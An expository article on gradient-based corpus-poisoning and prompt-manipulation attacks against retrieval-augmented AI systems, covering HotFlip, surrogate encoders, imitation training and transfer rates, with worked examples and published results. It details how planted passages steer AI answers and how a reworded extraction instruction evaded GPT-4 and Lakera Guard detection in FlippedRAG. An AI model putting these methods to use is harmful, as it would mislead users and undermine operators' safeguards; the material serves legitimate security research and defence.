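# Gradient-based text attacks on hidden systems: using open surrogate models, and why the attacks often fail to transfer

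## What an attacker of a retrieval system can and cannot see

A gradient-based text attack edits the text that a machine-learning model reads, choosing the edits by a calculation on the model's internal numbers. The calculation requires a copy of the model. When the operator keeps the model hidden, an attacker can run the calculation on a similar open model (the surrogate) and then try the finished text on the hidden system (the target). A text that works on both has transferred. Search systems that supply passages to a language model are well suited to such attacks because many of them draw on web pages that anyone can edit.

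Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, showed that an outsider may need little knowledge of a retrieval system to attack it. They tested Co-STORM, an open-source program that searches the web and writes a cited report. They invented a Mexican restaurant near Austin and added a twelve-word recommendation of it to the search snippet of a Reddit page that kept appearing in Co-STORM's searches on the subject. When asked for the best Mexican food near Austin, Co-STORM listed the invented restaurant among real ones, described it as highly recommended and cited the Reddit page. The researchers altered the search results before the program received them, so nothing false went onto the live web. A real attacker would have to post a comment and run some ordinary searches, but would not have to know which models the program uses to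 select passages.

The same thing has worked on live systems. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) used ordinary accounts on public platforms to post about a concept they had made up. Within seven days, 8 of 10 AI-search services cited the posts. A BBC journalist put invented facts in a blog post, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated them as true, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026). In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the journalist said that a search engine at least shows readers the page, so they can tell when someone is boasting on their own website.

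These attacks didn't need gradients, because the Reddit page already ranked well and there were no genuine pages about the made-up concept to compete with. Attacks are harder when a model compares every passage with the question and discards most of them. OmniThink, another program in the restaurant study, keeps only the three pieces of text most similar to each section of its report. When the search engine had returned the planted text, OmniThink named the promoted product or business in 23% to 42% of runs, compared with 51% to 62% for Co-STORM. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the similarity filter, though the two programs differ in other ways. Gradient-based attacks on retrieval are designed to get past such filters.

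### From a text to a ranked list

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, or list of numbers, called the token embedding. An encoder is a model that turns the token embeddings of a whole text into a single vector, the text's embedding, which usually has several hundred numbers or more. Training gives texts on related subjects similar embeddings. A dense retriever is a search system that encodes the user's query, compares the result with the embedding of every passage in the collection, and returns the k most similar passages, where k is often between 5 and 20. Some retrievers use the same encoder for queries and passages, and others use a separate one for each. The operator normally computes the passage embeddings in advance, so a planted passage gets its embedding when the system indexes it, before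 anyone has asked a question.

Retrieval systems commonly measure similarity by dot product or cosine similarity. The dot product multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Cosine similarity divides that sum by the lengths of both vectors, so only their directions matter. Suppose a query has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), a legitimate passage has (0.8, 0.6) and a planted passage has (3, 0). The planted passage ranks first by dot product (1.8 against 0.96) but second by cosine similarity (0.6 against 0.96). With the dot product, an attacker can therefore raise a passage's score by lengthening its vector as well as by turning it towards the query. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) found dot-product retrieval more vulnerable, which they attribute to the larger space it leaves for optimisation. The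 difference disappears if the encoder scales all its vectors to the same length, as many do.

Many systems add a reranker, a second model that reorders the retriever's results. The reranker may move a planted passage down the list, or out of the part that the system uses.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), producing the ranked list is the first of two stages. In the second, the system pastes the chosen passages into a prompt with the user's question and some standing instructions, and a language model writes the answer from that prompt. Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the collection so that the retriever will return them. If the attacker wants a false answer, the added passage must be similar enough to the query to enter the prompt, and it must then lead the language model to give that answer even though the prompt may also contain legitimate passages that contradict it.

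### What a gradient is

In an attack on a retriever, the gradient has one entry for each of the several hundred numbers in a token's embedding. Each entry gives how fast, and in which direction, the similarity between the planted passage and a query changes when that number goes up a little. If an embedding had only two numbers and the gradient were (3, −1), raising the first number by 0.01 would raise the similarity score by about 0.03, and raising the second by 0.01 would lower it by about 0.01. Anyone who has the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass through the model. Without the parameters, an attacker would have to change each embedding number separately and read the score each time, and a hidden system seldom allows either.

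The gradient is reliable for small changes to a token's embedding. Swapping one word for another changes all the numbers in that embedding at once, often by a lot, so the gradient can only estimate the swap's effect. HotFlip, the method behind most attacks in this field, uses that estimate to choose replacement words.

### Levels of access

What an attacker can do depends on how much of the target is visible.

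| What the attacker sees of the target | What the attacker can do with it |
|---|---|
| Parameters and gradients | Compute the gradient on the target itself, without a surrogate |
| Similarity scores | Try an edit and keep it if the score goes up |
| Ranked results | Check whether the passage reached the top k, and at which position; an improvement too small to change the order does not show |
| Final answers only | Check whether the answer changed; after a failure, the cause could lie in retrieval or in the language model |
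| Nothing | Write the passage, plant it and leave it |

Access to a model's parameters and gradients is called "white-box", and researchers use "black-box" for almost any lesser access. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, a black-box attacker cannot even send queries to the retriever, whereas many older studies let the attacker query the target freely. A claim that an attack works in the black-box setting therefore means little unless the reader knows which row of the table applies.

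Commercial products tend to reveal less than a ranked list of results but more than a final answer alone, because they print citations. A citation shows that the system retrieved the page, but the system may also retrieve pages without citing them.

A surrogate attack needs only the access in the bottom row. The attacker has all the surrogate's parameters, computes every gradient on it, and uses the target only after the passage is finished. The access in the rows between is useful but optional. Scores or rankings let the attacker check whether a text has transferred before relying on it, and they can serve as training data for a surrogate closer to the target. An attacker who can send queries can also do without gradients and improve the text by trial and error. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a contest between attacks on image classifiers and defences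 against them, describes this method as much slower for each example but says it does not require training a substitute first.

Whatever access they have to the model, attackers also need a way to get text into the collection and some idea of what users will ask. Adding text is often easy on the open web. Of 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tested, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. It is harder with a company's internal document store. Attackers need to anticipate users' questions because the retriever measures a text's similarity to a particular query. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) compared the assumptions behind twelve earlier attacks on RAG systems. Seven required gradients from the retriever and one required its outputs. The remaining four required neither, but each assumed that the attacker knew the users' queries or at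 least a set of queries on the topic. An attack listed in the access table as needing little access can therefore still depend on knowledge that an outsider would lack.

### Two success rates and their product

The retrieval success rate is the share of queries for which the planted passage appears in the top k results. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker reaches the goal. The goal varies by study and may be a particular false answer, a refusal to answer, or the mention of a product.

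Papers do not use the two names consistently, so two papers that report the same "attack success rate" may have measured different stages of the system. *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports a "top-k attack success rate", the percentage of queries that retrieve at least one planted passage. That is a retrieval success rate as defined here, and it does not measure the system's answers. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, "attack success rate" means the share of questions that receive the attacker's chosen answer.

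A simple identity connects the stages:

P(answer changed) = P(passage retrieved) × P(answer changed, given that the passage was retrieved)

In the restaurant study and the other topics that Zhang and colleagues tested with Co-STORM, one altered page reached the program in 60.6% of runs. When it did, the report named the promoted product or business 50.6% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 30.7%, which matches the overall rate they measured. This calculation is exact if the answer never changes without the passage. That was true here, because an invented name can hardly come from anywhere else. But a language model may well give a false medical answer unprompted. In that case, the experiment also needs a run without the planted passage to show how often the error occurs anyway. If the system has a reranker, the passage should count as retrieved only when it reaches the prompt.

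Both factors must come from the same system and the same queries. An experimenter who pastes the passage straight into the prompt estimates only the second factor, which is how likely the passage is to mislead the language model once it is there. This test doesn't measure how often the system would retrieve the passage.

MIRAGE is an attack that rewrites a document in fluent prose, using feedback from surrogate models. Its results can mislead a reader who looks only at the retrieval rate or only at the attack success rate. Chen and colleagues leave the attack success rate blank where the retriever never returned the passage, and for one rival method it exceeds the retrieval rate by 26 percentage points. Their attack success rates therefore make sense only as rates among retrieved cases. The table below shows how MIRAGE's figures change with k on biomedical questions, when the attacker plants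 one document and wants an answer that supports a false claim. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Passages retrieved (k) | Retrieval success rate | Attack success once retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75.7% | 78.3% | 59.3% |
| 10 | 85.9% | 68.1% | 58.5% |
| 20 | 95.1% | 62.8% | 59.7% |

A longer list of retrieved documents includes the planted document more often but also surrounds it with more legitimate text, and the two effects almost cancel. Judging longer lists by the retrieval column alone would overstate their danger, and judging them by the next column alone would overstate their value as a defence.

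The product can also change which of two attacks looks stronger. In the same test with k at 5, a method called PARADOX changed 65.0% of answers when its document was retrieved, and a version of PoisonedRAG that puts likely queries in front of the false text changed 56.3%. But the retriever returned the PARADOX document for only 38.8% of queries, against 69.6% for PoisonedRAG, so overall success was about 25% for PARADOX and 39% for PoisonedRAG.

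### Where the idea of transfer came from

Attacking one model through another predates RAG and began with images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found that a barely visible change to a picture could make a network misclassify it, and that the same change could make a second network, trained on different pictures, misclassify it too.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this observation into a procedure. Their attacker could send images to a hidden classifier and see only the label it assigned, not the more informative probabilities behind it. They trained a substitute network on these labels, used its gradients to alter images, and sent the altered images to the hidden model. A classifier hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them. The researchers partly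 explained this result by observing that the substitutes' gradients correlated with the target's. A few months later, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google with a substitute trained on 800 queries, and reached error rates of 96.19% and 88.94%.

These numbers made transfer famous, but success rates varied widely from the start. In tests on handwritten digits in the same paper, decision trees misclassified between 47% and 89% of the images made to fool other kinds of model, while a neural network misclassified between 0.8% and 38%. The 2018 contest report put the share of examples that transfer between a few percent and almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, says that an attacker who trains a model on separate data relies "somewhat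 on luck", and that imitating the target's outputs improves the odds.

The high figures from those experiments may not carry over to attacks on a retriever. The image attacks counted any wrong label as a success, and there were only ten possible digits. A planted passage has to rank above nearly everything else in the collection, and the Natural Questions collection that Zhong and colleagues used holds about 2.6 million passages. An image attack can also change pixels by very small amounts, for which a gradient is a good guide, while a text attack can only swap whole tokens.

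## How HotFlip uses a gradient to choose replacement words

HotFlip treats replacing a token as a move from one token embedding to another. It uses the gradient at the old embedding to estimate how much the move will change the model's score. The attacker makes this estimate for every token in the vocabulary, tests the most promising tokens on the model itself, and keeps the best.

### The first-order estimate

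Suppose an attacker wants to replace one token of a passage and leave the others alone. The passage's similarity to a query, s, then depends only on the embedding e at that position. If g is the gradient of s at the current embedding, and e′ is the embedding of a possible replacement, then

s(e′) − s(e) ≈ g · (e′ − e)

where the raised dot stands for a dot product. The exact change includes further terms, which grow with the square and higher powers of the distance between the two embeddings. HotFlip ignores those terms, so its result is a first-order estimate.

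The term g · e is the same for every candidate, so many attackers leave it out and rank candidates by g · e′ alone. This doesn't change the ranking, but the scores no longer estimate the size of the gain. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) keeps the full difference. It applies HotFlip to a model's written reasoning so that other models learn less from copying it.

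*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the method, wrote the estimate differently. The paper attacked a model that read text character by character, and represented each character by a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the place reserved for that character and 0 everywhere else. Its estimate is the gradient entry for the new character minus the entry for the old one. The two versions agree because looking up an embedding amounts to multiplying a one-hot vector by the table of all embeddings, so the gradient entry for any character equals g · (that character's embedding).

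The estimate saves many trial runs. One backward pass gives the gradient at every position of the passage, and the attacker already has the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, so estimating the effects of replacements only requires multiplying gradients and embeddings. A passage of 50 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,000 give 1.5 million possible replacements. Measuring their effects exactly would take 1.5 million runs of the encoder, or 30,000 for a single position.

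Replacing one token at a time is itself a shortcut. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024) calculated in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about 10^135 passages of 30 tokens. Nobody can search them all, so attackers improve an existing passage step by step and may miss the best one.

### A worked example

Suppose token embeddings have two numbers. The gradient at the chosen position is (1.0, 0.5), the current token has the embedding (0, 0), and the vocabulary offers three replacements. Token A has the embedding (2, 0), so its estimated gain is 1.0 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.0. The last column gives the real gain, which the attacker measures by putting each token into the passage and running the encoder again.

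| Candidate | Embedding | Estimated gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | (1, 1) | 1.5 | 1.2 |

All three gains are smaller than estimated because, in this example, the score flattens out between the old token and each replacement. Token A still gives the largest gain, so the attacker accepts it. With a shortlist of two, the attacker would have tried only A and C. If A had lowered the score, the attacker would have taken C, and if neither had raised it, the attacker would have kept the old token.

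Token C lies closer to the direction of the gradient than A does, but A gets the higher estimate because its embedding is farther from the current one. Distant replacements thus tend to get large estimates, whether positive or negative, and first-order estimates are least reliable at those distances. This is a good reason to check the shortlist with trial runs.

### The first attacks, on classifiers

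Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a classifier that sorted news items into four topics. In one item, changing a single letter of the word "mood" switched the classifier's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95% confidence). Most items needed more changes, so the researchers used a beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step (ten in this case) instead of only the best one. The attack succeeded against 98.16% of items. When the researchers required the classifier to be at least 50% confident in the wrong topic, the attack changed 4.18% of the characters on average. The changes had little effect on human readers, whose median accuracy at naming the topic fell from 87.49% to 85.71%.

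The researchers then trained the classifier on texts that HotFlip had altered, a defence known as adversarial training. This lowered the attack's success rate to 69.32%. Training on texts with randomly changed characters lowered it only to 95.63%.

Attacks that replaced whole words were much harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues tried HotFlip on a model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. Replacing "good" with "bad" would change the correct answer as well as the model's, so they allowed a replacement only if the two words had similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and they did not replace very common words such as "the". Under these rules they could create only 41 successful examples, 2% of the reviews the model had classified correctly.

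An attacker who plants a new passage in a search collection can drop these rules and replace any token with any other, because the passage has no original meaning to preserve. The resulting text usually reads as gibberish.

### From classifiers to search collections

Zhong and colleagues used this freedom to attack dense retrievers. They wanted each planted passage to appear in the results for many queries, including queries that they had not seen, so they maximised its average similarity to a set of training queries:

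(1/n) × [E_q(q₁) · E_p(a) + … + E_q(qₙ) · E_p(a)]

Here a is the planted passage, q₁ to qₙ are the queries, and E_q and E_p are the encoders for queries and passages. The attack starts from a random 50-token passage from the collection and repeats the following steps 5,000 times:

1. Draw a batch of 64 training queries and pick one position in the passage at random.
2. Compute the gradient of the average similarity at that position, estimate the effect of every token in the vocabulary, and put the best 100 on a shortlist.
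3. Try each of the 100 in the passage and measure the real average similarity.
4. Accept the best replacement if it beats the current passage. Otherwise leave the passage as it is.

This adds up to 500,000 trials for each passage. Without the shortlist, trying a vocabulary of 30,000 at every step would take 150 million.

A single passage cannot resemble every question, so Zhong and colleagues grouped training queries with similar embeddings and optimised one passage for each group. They planted the passages in the Natural Questions collection and counted the attack as successful for a query if at least one of them appeared in the top 20 results. With 50 passages, the attack succeeded for 99.4% of queries on Contriever, which was trained without labelled pairs of questions and passages. It succeeded for 18.8% on DPR-nq, which was trained on such pairs from Natural Questions. With 500 passages,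 it succeeded for at least half of the queries on every retriever tested.

Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, reran the original code and wrote a faster version. The table shows the share of Natural Questions test queries for which the attack succeeded with 50 planted passages.

| Retriever | Original study | Rerun of the original code | Faster version |
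|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 99.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Contriever-ms (further trained on labelled web searches) | 80.9% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| ANCE | 34.3% | 34.5% | 43.4% |
| DPR-mul (DPR trained on several datasets) | 28.3% | 24.4% | 31.5% |
| DPR-nq | 18.8% | 7.0% | 12.0% |

The rerun reproduced the overall pattern, but some figures were more than ten percentage points higher or lower than in the original paper. The largest discrepancy on Natural Questions was for a single planted passage on Contriever-ms, where the original paper reported a success rate of 0.5% and the rerun 48.4%. Li and colleagues suspect a typing error in the original. Each passage took so long to make that they could rerun the 50-passage experiments only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences.

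On the same hardware, a single graphics processor, the faster version cut the time for one passage from about 4 hours to 15 minutes, or from 200 hours to 12.5 for 50 passages. Part of the saving came from averaging the query embeddings in advance, which let Li and colleagues compute one similarity at each trial instead of 64. This works because similarity is a dot product, so the average of a passage's similarities to many queries equals its similarity to the average query. For example, the passage (3, 1) has similarities of 3 and 1 to the queries (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average 2, and its similarity to the average query (0.5, 0.5) is also 2. Li and colleagues also processed the trials in batches. For a given set of queries, averaging them first doesn't change the result, so the gap between the last two columns on ANCE must come from chance or from other details of the programs.

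### Why Contriever is such an easy target

The attack's success against Contriever depends heavily on the length of the passage embeddings, which affects the score because Contriever ranks passages by dot product. When Zhong and colleagues capped the length of all embeddings at 1.75, the attack's success fell from 99.4% to 0.6%, while the retriever's ordinary accuracy fell only from 56.7% to 53.4%. With cosine similarity, the attack never succeeded. An attacker who knew about the cap could optimise for direction instead. Zhong and colleagues also caution that attacks on a narrower set of queries may depend less on length.

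Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they attacked ArguAna, a collection of arguments. The passages they made for Contriever had embeddings about five times as long as those of ordinary passages (8.51 against 1.69). For Dragon+, a newer retriever that resisted the attack better, the attack passages' embeddings were only 8% longer than ordinary ones. Interpreting the 99.4% figure therefore requires knowing whether embedding length affects the system's scoring.

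That attack on ArguAna used no queries. Li and colleagues instead optimised for similarity to passages from the collection. On Contriever, planting passages equal to 0.01% of the collection reached more than 80% of test queries, both in ArguAna and in FiQA, a set of financial questions. That is about one passage for ArguAna and six for FiQA. The method did little against the two DPR models or Dragon+. So the attacker's need to know users' questions, which limits many attacks on RAG systems, is much weaker for some retrievers than for others.

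Zhong and colleagues also reported that their passages "transfer" to new questions and collections. For example, passages optimised for Contriever on Natural Questions were retrieved for 94.1% of queries in FiQA. The retriever was Contriever in both cases, so this result does not show transfer to a different encoder, the kind that matters for attacking a hidden system. In both their tests and those of Li and colleagues, success was close to zero when passages were moved to a different encoder.

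The attack also requires a retriever that has a gradient. BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the query, has no trained parameters, so *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) excludes it from its tests of gradient-based corpus poisoning.

### Gradient-chosen against random replacements

An attacker who tries 100 tokens at each of 5,000 steps might succeed without a gradient, so a high success rate alone does not show that the gradient was useful. Researchers have compared HotFlip with random replacements to test whether the gradient helps.

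In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) used HotFlip to attack four versions of the language model GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. They aimed to raise each model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the text. At each chosen position, they used the gradient to shortlist 50 replacement tokens and then tried them all. For comparison, they put random tokens at the same positions. In the smallest GPT-2, with up to 30% of tokens replaced, HotFlip raised the loss from about 3.92 to 11.03, while random tokens raised it to 8.52. HotFlip raised the loss more than random tokens did in all six models, both at this rate and with 5% of tokens replaced.

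This comparison overstates how much the gradient helps, because HotFlip had 50 tries at each position and the random method had one. Chan and colleagues also varied the size of the shortlist. HotFlip reached a loss of 8.91 with one token on the shortlist, barely above the random method's 8.52, and 11.65 with 100 tokens. The one-token comparison is only approximate, because HotFlip rejects replacements that don't raise the loss and so may make fewer of them when it has only one candidate. Even so, most of HotFlip's advantage seems to have come from trying many tokens and keeping the best. It is unknown how well the random method would have done with 50 tries at each position.

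Su and colleagues had already run the fairer test on retrievers in 2024. They gave both methods 150 candidates per step and planted one passage of 30 tokens. On Natural Questions, HotFlip succeeded for 91.1% of queries on Contriever, against 80.2% for random candidates. The gap was wider on ANCE, at 65.7% against 31.0%. On DPR-nq both methods failed almost completely, at 2.0% and 1.7%. These rates are useful for comparing the two methods, but they can't be compared with those of Zhong and colleagues. Su and colleagues searched only 10,000 passages, so a planted passage had far fewer competitors.

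In the same study, random replacement needed 900 candidates per step to match HotFlip with 30. The gradient therefore cut the number of candidates about 30-fold in that test, but an attacker with enough computing time and unlimited trials could have reached a similar result without it.

The individual estimates are rather poor. Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of tokens with the real effect of each one. The top-ranked token was the best 9% of the time, and the best token was among the top ten 58% of the time. They also found that HotFlip is inefficient because it considers only one random position per step. Their method spreads the 150 candidates over all 30 positions, five to each, which raised success on ANCE from 65.7% to 80.9%.

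Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, found similar noise when searching for short texts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside the language model Gemma 2 2B. They tested Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a descendant of HotFlip that shortlists tokens by the same estimate, and sampled replacements from the 1,024 tokens with the best estimates. Tokens near the top of this ranking were hardly more likely to help than those near the bottom, but they accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The top ranks occasionally included an exceptionally good replacement among many useless ones, and GCG had to test the tokens to identify it.

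In their experiment, Cardoso and colleagues also found many good replacements that the gradient had ranked low, by sampling words to which the language model gave high probability at that position. Their own method starts from a search without gradients, then alternates between such samples and tokens chosen by the gradient. It activated the feature more strongly than GCG did in 70.4% of 486 cases.

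### What changes when the model is a surrogate

An attack can still work with an inaccurate gradient because it tries candidate replacements on the real model before choosing one. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) makes use of this by replacing GCG's gradient with a predicted one.

An attacker who works on a surrogate loses this protection. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) edits documents to get past the filters of a RAG system that uses Contriever, with ANCE as the surrogate. ANCE's gradient is used to make the shortlist, and a language model then removes the candidates that read worst. The exact measurement that decides between the rest is also made on ANCE, so Contriever has no part in choosing the replacement words.

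Suppose the table in the worked example gives the gains on the surrogate. On the hidden target, suppose token A lowers the score by 0.3 and token C raises it by 0.8. An attacker with access to the target would try A, see the score fall, and choose C instead. An attacker with only the surrogate would measure a gain of 1.4 for A and accept it, and the same error can happen at any of the thousands of later steps.

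## Choosing or training a surrogate for a hidden encoder

How often a surrogate leads the attacker to the wrong token depends on how similar it is to the target. An attacker can download an open encoder and use it unchanged, look for one built on the same base model as the target, optimise on several encoders at once, or train a model to imitate the target. Only imitation requires querying the target or a public service that runs the same encoder.

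### An open encoder used as it is

Downloading an open encoder is free and doesn't alert the target's operator. The attacker expects different encoders to score texts similarly because developers train them for the same purpose and often on the same public data. This expectation fails for passages made with HotFlip alone, for which Li and colleagues found near-zero transfer rates.

*Topic-FlipRAG* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had more success with an attack that relies only partly on gradients. The attack tries to move a RAG system's answers towards one side of a controversy, across a set of questions on the same topic. A language model first edits a document that takes the desired side, so that it covers more of the points users ask about. A gradient search then adds a ten-token phrase. The surrogate for this search is a public ranking model built on BERT, a language model Google released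 in 2018.

The researchers compared this attack with three others on documents from a debate website. Collision and PAT are older gradient attacks that add a phrase to a document, and PAT also requires the phrase to read fluently. The version of PoisonedRAG tested here uses no gradient and puts one of the topic's questions at the start of the document. The table shows the share of edited documents that moved up the ranking, averaged over attacks for and against each proposition.

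| Attack | BERT ranker, gradients visible | Contriever, hidden | ANCE, hidden | DPR, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic-FlipRAG | 77.2% | 50.6% | 43.9% | 42.1% |
| Collision | 46.0% | 21.4% | 17.4% | 15.7% |
| PAT | 34.9% | 14.7% | 16.5% | 11.3% |
| PoisonedRAG | 36.3% | 23.8% | 29.7% | 26.3% |

Using a surrogate explains at most part of the drop from the BERT column to the others. PoisonedRAG has no surrogate, and its rate still fell by 7 to 13 percentage points, so the hidden retrievers seem to be harder to influence by any method. But Collision fell further, by 25 to 30 points. It beat PoisonedRAG on the visible model and did worse on all three hidden ones.

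Gong and colleagues attribute their attack's smaller proportional losses to both the language model's edits and the gradient, but the gradient phrase contributed more to the ranking than the edits did. In a test on a full RAG system, the attack raised the desired side's share of the top three results by 27.4 percentage points, compared with 16.6 points without the language model's edits and 8.3 without the gradient phrase.

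A document counts as "moved up" even if it rises only one place, so these rates can't be compared with the retrieval success rates in earlier sections. On another collection, when the attacker could see the target model's gradients, 99.3% of the edited documents moved up but only 18.4% reached the top 50.

An attacker who finds no suitable open model can train one on public data for the same task, again without contacting the target. *Q-FAKER* (Na, Choi and Lee, 2025) did this for text classifiers. It added a single layer of about 1,000 parameters to the language model GPT-2, trained that layer on data the target had not been trained on, and used the gradients to steer GPT-2 as it rewrote the second half of a message. The attack had one try per message and succeeded if the target gave a wrong label. The same method succeeded for 54.6% and 43.3% of messages on two datasets of sensitive information,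 but for only 5.1% and 0.7% on two datasets of spam. An attacker with no access to the target could not have told from the method alone which result to expect.

### A surrogate with the same base model

Developers usually build an encoder by taking a general language model such as BERT and training it further for search. Two encoders built from the same model share a vocabulary and started with the same parameters, which gives some reason to expect similar gradients.

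The evidence that a similar architecture helps attacks transfer is mixed. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) edits documents while preserving their meaning, and tested the finished documents on five other retrievers. They did best on DPR, reaching the top ten for 72.8% of queries, against an average of 64.7%. The paper attributes this to DPR's architectural similarity to Contriever. ColBERTv2, which compares texts token by token instead of through a single vector, was more resistant, at 61.4%. But HotFlip passages failed to transfer between a group of encoders that included both Contriever and DPR, so a similar architecture is not enough by itself.

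To use this option, the attacker has to find out or guess what the target is built on. Published details can be enough for a good guess. In *Can't Hide Behind the API*, Tamber, Xian and Lin (2024) inferred that a Cohere encoder was probably a version of BERT. Cohere had published the encoder's tokenizer, which was of a type made for BERT. The encoder also accepted at most 512 tokens and returned 1,024 numbers, both of which fit the larger version of BERT. An OpenAI encoder that accepted 8,192 tokens and returned 3,072 numbers was probably built on something else.

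Researchers can also assume knowledge of the target's architecture without saying so. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models*, describe an attacker who knows nothing about it. Yet they say they chose a surrogate based on BERT because the target, coCondenser, was based on BERT. An attacker without that information might have picked a less suitable model.

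### Several surrogates at once

An attacker who can't tell which open encoder is closest to the target can optimise on several and accept only replacements that raise their average score. In the worked example in the previous section, token A gained more than token C on the surrogate (1.4 against 1.2), but only C raised the target's score. Suppose that on a second surrogate, A lowers the score by 0.5 and C raises it by 0.7. The average gains are then 0.45 for A and 0.95 for C, so the attacker picks C.

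Averaging across surrogates helps only when they make different mistakes. If they all overrate the same candidate because they share a base model or training data, the attacker will still choose it. Each extra surrogate also requires another gradient computation and another set of trial runs at every step. If the surrogates have different vocabularies, their shortlists of tokens don't match directly, so the attacker must translate between them.

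Attacks on image classifiers commonly use several surrogates. The retrieval attacks described in this section each optimise on only one, so their results don't show how much averaging over several surrogates would help with planted passages. Tamber and colleagues trained one model to reproduce the embeddings of two commercial encoders, but their goal was a better search model.

### Imitating the target

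In imitation, the attacker trains a surrogate on the target's observed behaviour instead of guessing about the target. Papernot and colleagues did this early on, training substitutes on the labels that hidden image classifiers assigned. In 2020, Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song applied the idea to machine translation. They sent sentences to commercial translation services, trained their own models on the results, and used these models' gradients to find inputs that the services mistranslated. In *Order-Disorder* (2022), which introduced PAT, Jiawei Liu and colleagues extended imitation to search by training a surrogate on the order in which a hidden model ranked documents.

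For a retriever, the procedure has four steps:

1. Send ordinary queries to the target and record the passages it returns. If the system shows only an answer, the attacker has to get it to reveal the passages as well.
2. Turn the results into training pairs. Each pair consists of a passage that the target preferred for a query and one that it ranked lower or did not return.
3. Train the surrogate to give the preferred passage the higher score.
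4. Compare the two models' rankings on queries left out of the training.

In the third step, Chen and colleagues used a loss that, with one passage of each kind, is

L = −log [ R(q, d⁺) / (R(q, d⁺) + R(q, d⁻)) ]

Here R is the surrogate's score, q the query, d⁺ the preferred passage and d⁻ the other passage. If the surrogate scores the preferred passage 3 and the other 1, the loss is −log 0.75, or about 0.29. If the scores are swapped, the loss is about 1.39. Training adjusts the surrogate's parameters to reduce the average loss.

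### FlippedRAG

The same group at Wuhan University developed its 2024 attack into FlippedRAG (2025), which applies all of these steps to a complete RAG system. The attacker can chat with the system and edit some documents in its collection, but can't query the retriever directly. To get training data, the attacker asks an ordinary question and adds an instruction to copy out the passages the language model has received, which reveals the retriever's top three results. In pilot tests, ChatGPT also reproduced its retrieved sources when told to.

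A defender could intervene at this step, but simple filters may fail. GPT-4, used as a detector, caught the original instruction 90% of the time, and the commercial filter Lakera Guard caught it every time. A reworded instruction reduced these rates to 10% and 0%.

The surrogate started as the same public BERT ranker that Topic-FlipRAG uses unchanged. In the 2024 study, the lower-ranked passage in each training pair was random, so it was easy to tell from a relevant one. FlippedRAG drew many of these passages from the top of the untrained surrogate's ranking, so that training concentrated on cases where the surrogate was likely to disagree with the target. It then used PAT on the trained surrogate to write a short phrase, and put the phrase at the start of documents that took the desired side.

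The next table compares this with PAT on the untrained ranker, for 30 controversial topics. The overlap column shows how many of the target's top ten results were also in the trained surrogate's top ten. An answer from the language model Llama 3 counts as shifted if it moved towards the attacker's side, even if only from opposition to neutrality. The figures are averages over attacks for and against each proposition.

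| Hidden retriever | Overlap after training | Documents moved up: untrained → trained | Answers shifted: untrained → trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 62.6% | 71.3% → 76.2% | 41.7% → 56.7% |
| coCondenser | 61.9% | 58.0% → 63.2% | 21.7% → 38.3% |
| ANCE | 56.7% | 63.6% → 72.1% | 36.7% → 45.0% |

Imitation helped against every retriever. Over all six combinations of retriever and side, the number of shifted answers rose from 60 out of 180 to 84. The samples are small, with 30 topics per combination and gains of two to six topics in each. Some answers would also have shifted without any attack. In the Topic-FlipRAG experiments, which used a scale from 0 (opposed) to 2 (in favour), answers varied by about 0.24 on average with unaltered documents, roughly half of the 0.49 measured under attack. This variation affects untrained and trained surrogates alike, so the comparison between them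 is more reliable than either rate alone.

The surrogate's top ten still lacked about four of the target's top ten results. Agreement was even weaker near the top of the list, which matters most when the system uses only three passages. Rank-biased overlap, which gives the highest places the most weight, was between 46% and 49%. Two competent rankers would agree on many results even if neither had been trained to imitate the other, so the overlap doesn't show how much the surrogate learned from the target.

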